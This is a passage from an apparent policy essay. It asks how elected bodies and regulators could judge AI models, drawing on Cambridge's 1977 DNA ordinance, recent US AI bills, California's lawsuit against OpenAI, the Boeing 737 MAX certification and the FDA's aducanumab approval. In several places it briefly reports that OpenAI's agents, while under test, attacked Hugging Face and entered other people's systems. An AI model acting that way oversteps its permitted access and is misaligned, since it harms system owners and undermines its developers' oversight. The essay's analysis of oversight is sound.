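The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He explained in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find experts without a fixed view.

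Sullivan instead chose residents with different backgrounds, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun from a local hospital, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, which was also meant to advise him. None of the members had done biological research, but several knew something about disease or managing risk, so "lay" meant only that they came from outside the field.

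Its task was to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The members received the NIH guidelines and material from both sides. They could request laboratory plans, get reports from the universities' biohazard committees and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. They met twice a week for four months, about 35 times in all, and heard arguments from both sides much as a jury would.

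In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra local conditions. On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci then joined the other eight members in voting for the board's proposals, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

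### What the ordinance required

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every such experiment in the city. It also added several requirements of its own:

- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria, of a grade called EK2, as a second barrier in case the physical one failed.
- Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any were surviving in their workers' intestines.
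- Each university's biohazards committee needed a member from the community with no ties to the university.
- Any experiment that NIH considered too hazardous for P3 and EK2 together was forbidden in Cambridge.

The city's new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review all proposals and inspect laboratories. A laboratory that violated the rules could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close it.

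| Job | Who did it in Cambridge |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | NIH graded the experiments, and the council chose the highest grade it would allow, on the review board's advice |
| Testing | The universities, which had to check their organisms and monitor their workers |
| Making the determination | The Cambridge Biohazards Committee, which checked each proposal against the rules |
| Deciding the consequence | The council set the ban and the fines in advance, and the health commissioner could close a laboratory |
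| Reviewing the decision | Nobody in particular, so a dispute would have gone to the courts or back to the council |

### Did the residents judge well?

The conditions the board set are the best evidence that its members understood the issue. Testing for antibiotic resistance, for example, makes sense because a doctor treating an infected worker would need a drug that still works. A careful outsider can understand this reason without being able to design the experiment. The board also reached agreement, after a dispute that had split the council 5–4.

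People often cite what happened later as further evidence. Cambridge Day reports that nobody has linked a public health crisis to this research, in Cambridge or anywhere else, and that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. But places with looser rules also avoided a crisis, so the safety record does not show that Cambridge's extra conditions prevented anything. The industry's growth is better evidence that strict local rules did not drive companies away. The council revived the board in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*), and companies such as Biogen arrived after the city had rules for them.

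A less flattering reading is that the residents mostly approved what federal experts had already written. NIH had sorted the experiments and devised the containment levels. The scientists who favoured the research also had the more polished case, and a board that works like a jury can be swayed by the side that argues better.

Both readings are largely right, and they concern different jobs. The board judged whether the experts' precautions were enough for the people who lived nearby, and asked for more where it thought they weren't. It did not and could not measure how dangerous the experiments were. The council then gave the precautions legal force. But the city's power ended at its boundary. Councillor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

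### What Congress has proposed for AI

No elected body appears to have ruled on an AI model. Legislators have written rules, proposed more and questioned officials, but the formal rulings so far have come from company executives and governments' executive branches.

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, the Energy Department would run classified tests of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including attacks by expert teams on its safeguards. Developers would have to take part and hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. Developers that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

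But the bill has no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release its model no matter how badly the tests went. The department would write the developer a report and, within 360 days of the law's passage, recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Elected lawmakers would set the rules and collect evidence for better ones, but nobody would rule on individual models. That is a reasonable way to start if Congress acts on the evidence, but the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

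The bill's definitions show how hard it is to put technical ideas into law. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this definition covers a chatbot that ignores a word limit as well as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations" to check the largest developers. The sponsors later moved the safety provisions into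 a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Under that bill, Congress would define acceptable risk. A model's safeguards would have to ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Congress would also decide that help with a weapon does not count if the same help is already public. But developers would choose their own thresholds and assess their own models. A licensed verifier would check the very largest developers' work. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

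The definition of acceptable risk leaves out the numbers that matter most. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion a year and the model fails. No current test can distinguish between those two probabilities. Regulators of older industries require far lower probabilities even for much smaller accidents, so a model could satisfy the definition while posing a risk they would not allow.

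The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this division of labour on the grounds that specialists would carry out the assessments and the Commerce Department would step in only when a danger was imminent. But Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

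Sexton wants Congress to make that decision compulsory and give it either to CAISI or to licensed verifiers. A model that failed could not go on sale, although any block should have a time limit and be reversible where possible. He acknowledges that the White House could interfere with CAISI, and that verifiers paid by the developers could end up approving models without proper scrutiny. Under his plan, elected lawmakers would require a ruling and choose who makes it, but would not make it themselves.

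### A council hearing and a lawsuit

The New York City Council held a hearing on AI in October 2026. A hearing can inform councillors and embarrass witnesses, but it doesn't bind a developer. The hearings in Cambridge had more effect because the council followed them with a vote on work inside its own city. A council might soon be unable to do the same with a local AI laboratory, because the draft Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state and local laws aimed at the development of models.

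The draft would leave general laws alone, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is using two of them against OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he makes two claims:

- OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and by letting its agents into other people's systems.
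- Its testing was a public nuisance, because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed the social value of testing unsafely.

Under the second claim, a judge would have to weigh risk against benefit, much as developers and verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act. The judge, however, would do so after the event and with evidence from both sides.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would come to $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of the 80 incidents he cites as one violation. In that case, the ordered changes would matter far more than the fine. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI,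 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

Voters elected Bonta, but he is a single state executive official, not a legislature, and he cannot decide the case himself. He is reviewing what OpenAI did, not whether a model crossed a capability threshold. Unlike most reviewers of OpenAI's decisions, he can demand evidence. His office served a subpoena before suing, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the office's complaint that the company had not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

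| Proposal or action | Part played by elected people | Who would judge a model or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Set the rules and receive the evidence | The Energy Department tests, but nobody rules |
| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | Define acceptable risk | Developers, checked by licensed verifiers, with the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| Third Way's proposal | Require a ruling before release | CAISI or licensed verifiers |
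| New York City Council hearing | Question witnesses | Nobody |
| California lawsuit | An elected attorney general challenges past conduct | A judge |

### Staff, secrets and time

A legislature that wanted to rule on models would need people who could tell a good test from a bad one. Obernolte has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, which is unusual in Congress. Legislatures have sometimes employed their own experts. In 1976 the Massachusetts legislature had a Science Resource Office, which published a report on the Cambridge dispute, *Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge City Council*. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding it.

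When a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said the company had "released" the model involved, but OpenAI was still testing it. This small error could matter because several AI laws treat released and unreleased models differently.

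Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because the NSA's tests are classified and the Hawley–Blumenthal tests would be too. Members of Congress can see classified material because of the office they hold, but the staff who would explain it to them need security clearances. City councillors and state legislators generally lack this access, so they could not review a ruling based on those tests.

Time is the hardest of these for lawmakers to supply. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it up, and by mid-September eleven bills had cleared one committee but none had reached a vote of the whole House. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Between the draft's publication in June and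 November, Anthropic and OpenAI had ruled on Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and Opus 5.5.

Elected bodies can halt an activity much faster than they can judge it. The Cambridge council took two weeks from its first hearing to impose a moratorium, and another seven months to produce a rule. The delay was tolerable because the moratorium kept the riskier experiments on hold while the board studied them. Without a moratorium, a legislature that took seven months to judge an AI model would be ruling on one that its developer had probably already replaced.

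### Should legislators only set the limit?

The usual answer to these difficulties is that legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable and leave rulings on particular models to others. The Cambridge case supports this. The council debated once, set a limit for a whole class of experiments and let a committee apply it to each proposal, which also kept the mayor's dislike of Harvard out of later rulings. Legislators who voted on each model would have to set aside their feelings about the company, or about jobs in their districts, every time.

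But the council could set a clear limit only because NIH had already graded the experiments, so it just had to choose a point on the scale. AI has no agreed scale like this. Without one, a legislature that tries to set a limit will tend to use words like "outweigh", which leave the choice about risk to whoever applies them. Before the vote, experts would therefore need to describe a few levels of help that a model could give with a weapon or a cyberattack, and testers would have to be able to tell these levels apart. Legislators could then choose the level at which restrictions start and decide whether the developer has to prove that a model is below it.

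In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want government, academia and civil society to set thresholds together, rather than leaving the choice to legislators alone, and to include a safety margin for what is still unknown. Their proposal resembles both the stakeholder panel that specialists favoured in the Oxford survey and the mixed board that Sullivan rejected because the interested parties would fight over the neutral members. Sullivan's alternative, a board of residents with a budget for consultants, would suit AI thresholds fairly well. The board could spend four months considering where to set a limit, hear from companies and critics as witnesses, and advise a legislature that then has to vote in public.

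Legislators also have to decide who may change the limit later. In Cambridge, if NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city's committee still had to approve the change, so federal officials could not relax the city's rules alone. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Congress would have to approve any new definition of the models the bill covers, which protects against quiet loosening but could delay an urgent extension. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite of what Cambridge did. A Commerce Department official could exempt some models or developers by raising the amounts of computing and money that bring them under the law, but would need Congress to lower those amounts to cover more.

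## Aircraft and medicines: delegated certification and overruled experts

For decades, two American regulators have shared the work of judging dangerous products with people outside the agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certifying, an arrangement called delegated certification. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides itself whether to approve new medicines, but often asks outside experts for advice first. In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although almost all of its advisers had found the evidence inadequate.

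### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

US law allows the FAA to delegate testing and inspection to qualified people in the private sector. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 employees did this work, acting on the FAA's behalf when they found that part of an aircraft complied with the regulations. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of aircraft.

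These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate to gain expertise they lack. Flying had become very safe, with about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The team concluded that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved.

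The FAA did not stay involved enough in certifying the MAX. It first delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, then handed over others that it had meant to keep. It also gave up responsibility for safety documents on MCAS, the new flight-control software. The team believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

### What the FAA was and was not told

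The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by automatically moving a surface on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version with more power to move the tail surface at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. The report found several earlier warnings inside Boeing:

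- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's delegates knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegate agreed to the plan.
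- In 2015 a delegate asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS.
- In 2016 a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. The delegate did not pass them on to the FAA.

The committee accepts that the delegates did not always break the rules when they did not tell the FAA something. Boeing did not have to share the simulator result, for instance. A regulator that depends on a company's information has to specify what it wants to see, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to do that.

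The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated its certification plans to cover the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

Even a precise safety limit depended on an assumption that was easy to miss. The limit for a failure classed as "hazardous" was a probability of 10<sup>-7</sup>, or one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by 10<sup>-3</sup>, its figure for the chance that the plane would be in a particular part of its flying range at the time. The software itself therefore only had to satisfy

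*P*(failure) × 10<sup>-3</sup> ≤ 10<sup>-7</sup>, which gives *P*(failure) ≤ 10<sup>-4</sup>, or one in ten thousand.

The assumption made the software requirement a thousand times looser. The team said this was not standard practice and that the 10<sup>-3</sup> figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

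The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021).

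### Pressure on the delegates and a shortage of experts

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its own delegates, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, but the international team also found signs of pressure. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not ensure that delegates were independent enough.

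Delegates also had trouble reaching the FAA. Boeing's procedures required them to try to solve a problem within their unit first. They could contact the FAA directly on certain technical questions, but then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. A delegate who wanted to warn the FAA therefore had to let the company know. Similarly, an Apollo researcher who asks OpenAI to confirm a remark may reveal who made it.

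The FAA had only two technical staff covering each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA engineers might have been unable to judge compliance because they had been so little involved. Delegation can lead to more delegation, because engineers who no longer do the work lose the knowledge they need to check it, which gives the regulator even more reason to leave it to the company.

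Even when the FAA's specialists objected, their managers could overrule them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which managers sided with Boeing, including one about the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, also reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while seeking the MAX's recertification.

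Yet the inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. A compliance audit like those Illinois will require of AI developers might have found little wrong with the certification.

### What Congress changed in 2020

In October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, Congress had told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed a need for limits. In December 2020 the U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* removed that instruction and made several other changes:

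- The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will react, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell.
- The FAA approves each delegate and can remove one.
- FAA advisers monitor the delegates' work, and under the U.S. Code neither the company nor the FAA's leadership may forbid a delegate to talk to FAA staff.
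- Supervisors who put undue pressure on delegates face civil penalties, as AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* reports.

Congress kept delegation, so the delegates still work for the company. Keeping it was probably realistic, because the FAA could not quickly have hired hundreds of aircraft engineers. But Congress did order an outside review by a panel of 24. If a majority voted for it, panel members could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview staff, which is much more than the EU's scientific panel on AI can do. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect its delegates, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example over pay.

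The procedure for certifying changes to existing aircraft has been harder to fix. A company generally has to show that the changed parts, and any others they affect, meet the rules. The FAA followed this procedure on the MAX, the thirteenth model of a plane it had first certified in 1967, but the procedure did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes worked together. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used it, although only at high speeds. The inspector general recommended updating the procedure, and that recommendation is still listed as open.

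Europe's Code of Practice for AI has a similar weakness. It lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, so the developer has a reason to play down what is new, as Boeing's staff had in 2013.

### The FDA's advisers vote on aducanumab

When a drug is difficult to judge, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside specialists. The members hear from the company and the FDA's reviewers, usually in public, and vote on questions written by the FDA. The FDA need not follow the vote. The EU's scientific panel and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are also advisory, but the OpenAI group's members owe their positions to the company they are judging, unlike the members of an FDA committee.

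Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped its two main trials of the drug because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After more data came in, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 per cent, while the other showed no benefit. That difference was 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, which many doctors thought was too small for a patient or family to notice.

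On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether, given all the evidence, it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA's clinical reviewers favoured the drug, but its statistical reviewer did not.

### Approval on different grounds

On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval. This faster route lets the agency rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, if the company confirms the benefit later. Here the measure was the removal of amyloid plaques. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, so the members never voted on the grounds for the approval. Biogen had until 2030 to complete the follow-up study.

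Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. In the trials, about four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the staff of two House committees, called the FDA's process "rife with irregularities". (Aduhelm was the drug's brand name.) The staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and criticised the two for preparing a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA had considered the drug under the standard route for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after only three weeks of review. In 2025 the health department's inspector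 general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including Aduhelm's.

Because the document was joint, the committee did not get a fully separate account from the FDA. As with the MAX, people who were supposed to check a company's claims saw much of the evidence in a form the company had helped prepare. Contact between a regulator and a company is often useful, though, and this much contact does not prove that Biogen controlled the outcome.

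The European Medicines Agency then recommended against approval, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, limited its coverage to patients in clinical trials. Few patients received the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the follow-up study, so that study will not establish whether the drug worked. Biogen said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

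Later evidence gives some support to the FDA's view of amyloid. Two other drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in their trials, and advisory committees unanimously supported both. However, this does not show that aducanumab itself helped patients.

### How often the FDA departs from its committees' votes

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of its advisory committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. Approval followed 97 per cent of votes in favour, but also about a third of votes against. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), who studied the years 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA disagreed with 22 per cent of its committees' recommendations and was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters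 of those cases.

The two studies covered different years and counted decisions differently, but in both the FDA usually agreed with its advisers. Still, it was not unusual for the agency to approve a drug after a negative vote. It was less usual to approve one when no member had voted yes, and to do so on grounds the committee had not considered.

Binding votes would not be an obvious improvement, because committee members work part-time, depend on the company and the FDA for information, and do not answer to anyone for the result. A duty to give reasons leaves the decision with an accountable official and still makes the advice harder to ignore. US law already requires the FDA to document its rationale after a committee has advised it. The agency published its reasons for approving aducanumab, so outsiders could see that the grounds had changed, whereas they cannot check OpenAI's ruling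 on Astra in this way.

The aducanumab case suggests that an official who wants to overrule advisers on new grounds should also be required to put those grounds to them first. A second meeting would have delayed the approval by perhaps a few months. That delay would have mattered to patients with a progressive disease, but it was short compared with the nine years that Biogen had to confirm the benefit.

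| Job | Boeing 737 MAX | Aducanumab |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The FAA's regulations, partly applied in older versions | Congress and the FDA, which chose the route to approval after the vote |
| Testing the product | Mostly Boeing | Biogen |
| Making the determination | Boeing's delegates on many items, and the FAA on the rest | The FDA, with non-binding advice |
| Deciding the consequence | The FAA | The FDA, while Medicare decided whether to pay |
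| Reviewing the decision | Congress, the inspector general and an international team, after the crashes | Congress and an inspector general, after the approval |

### What carries over to AI

American AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because the staff who judge models at OpenAI and Anthropic act only for their employers, while Boeing's delegates had a formal duty to the FAA. The European arrangement is closer to the FAA's because developers answer to a regulator, but the AI Office is small and could become as dependent as the FAA was on what companies choose to tell it. The UK AI Security Institute is more likely to avoid this because its staff test models themselves, which keeps their skills current.

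Some writers on AI governance want to copy parts of the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends approval stages at which developers must show that a model is safe enough. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) puts more weight on information, because a regulator that can keep a product off the market can make its maker produce evidence that would otherwise not exist. The MAX case supports this, though the regulator has to know what evidence to ask for.

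Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the harm a model does depends on how people use it, which the model often cannot detect. The same persuasive email, for example, may be marketing or fraud. On this view, testing a model in isolation reveals much less about its safety than testing a drug does. This objection to the comparison with medicines is strong for everyday misuse but weaker for a capability such as designing a new pathogen, where a regulator may want to restrict access whatever most users intend.

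### Where the comparison fails

Aviation and medicine have more settled tests than AI does. Regulators broadly agree on what a randomised drug trial can show, and disputes such as the one over aducanumab are about how to interpret a trial's results. AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure and how to score it, as METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show. A licensing agency could not resolve this disagreement by copying the FDA's procedures, although its power to demand evidence might speed up the development of better tests.

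AI products also change much faster. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017. OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days after announcing that it was a Critical model. A follow-up study lasting until 2030 would be useless for an AI model that its developer will replace within a year. Reviewers would need continuous access during development, more like embedded evaluators than a committee that meets for a day.

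The lack of a long accident record may be the hardest difference to overcome. If *n* independent trials pass without an accident, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true accident rate is below about 3/*n*. If powerful AI models had been used for a combined 100 model-years without a catastrophe, that would rule out only a yearly risk above about 3 per cent per model. Ruling out a risk above one in a million would take about 3 million model-years. Airlines reach 3 million flights within weeks, so regulators can detect an unsafe aircraft from its record, as they did with the MAX, though only after two fatal crashes. For AI even the 3 per cent figure is too optimistic, because new models differ from old ones and a safe record with one is weaker evidence about the next.

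Unlike a faulty sensor, an attacker with an AI model searches for the conditions that will cause the most harm. The FAA could ground every MAX within hours, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

Near misses can provide some of the evidence that accidents provide in aviation, and AI developers had several in 2026. They are useful only if reports of them reach the people who need them and include how someone stopped the problem. The crew that landed safely in Jakarta on 28 October 2018 had found the switches that disabled MCAS, but the pilots who flew the plane the next morning did not know that.
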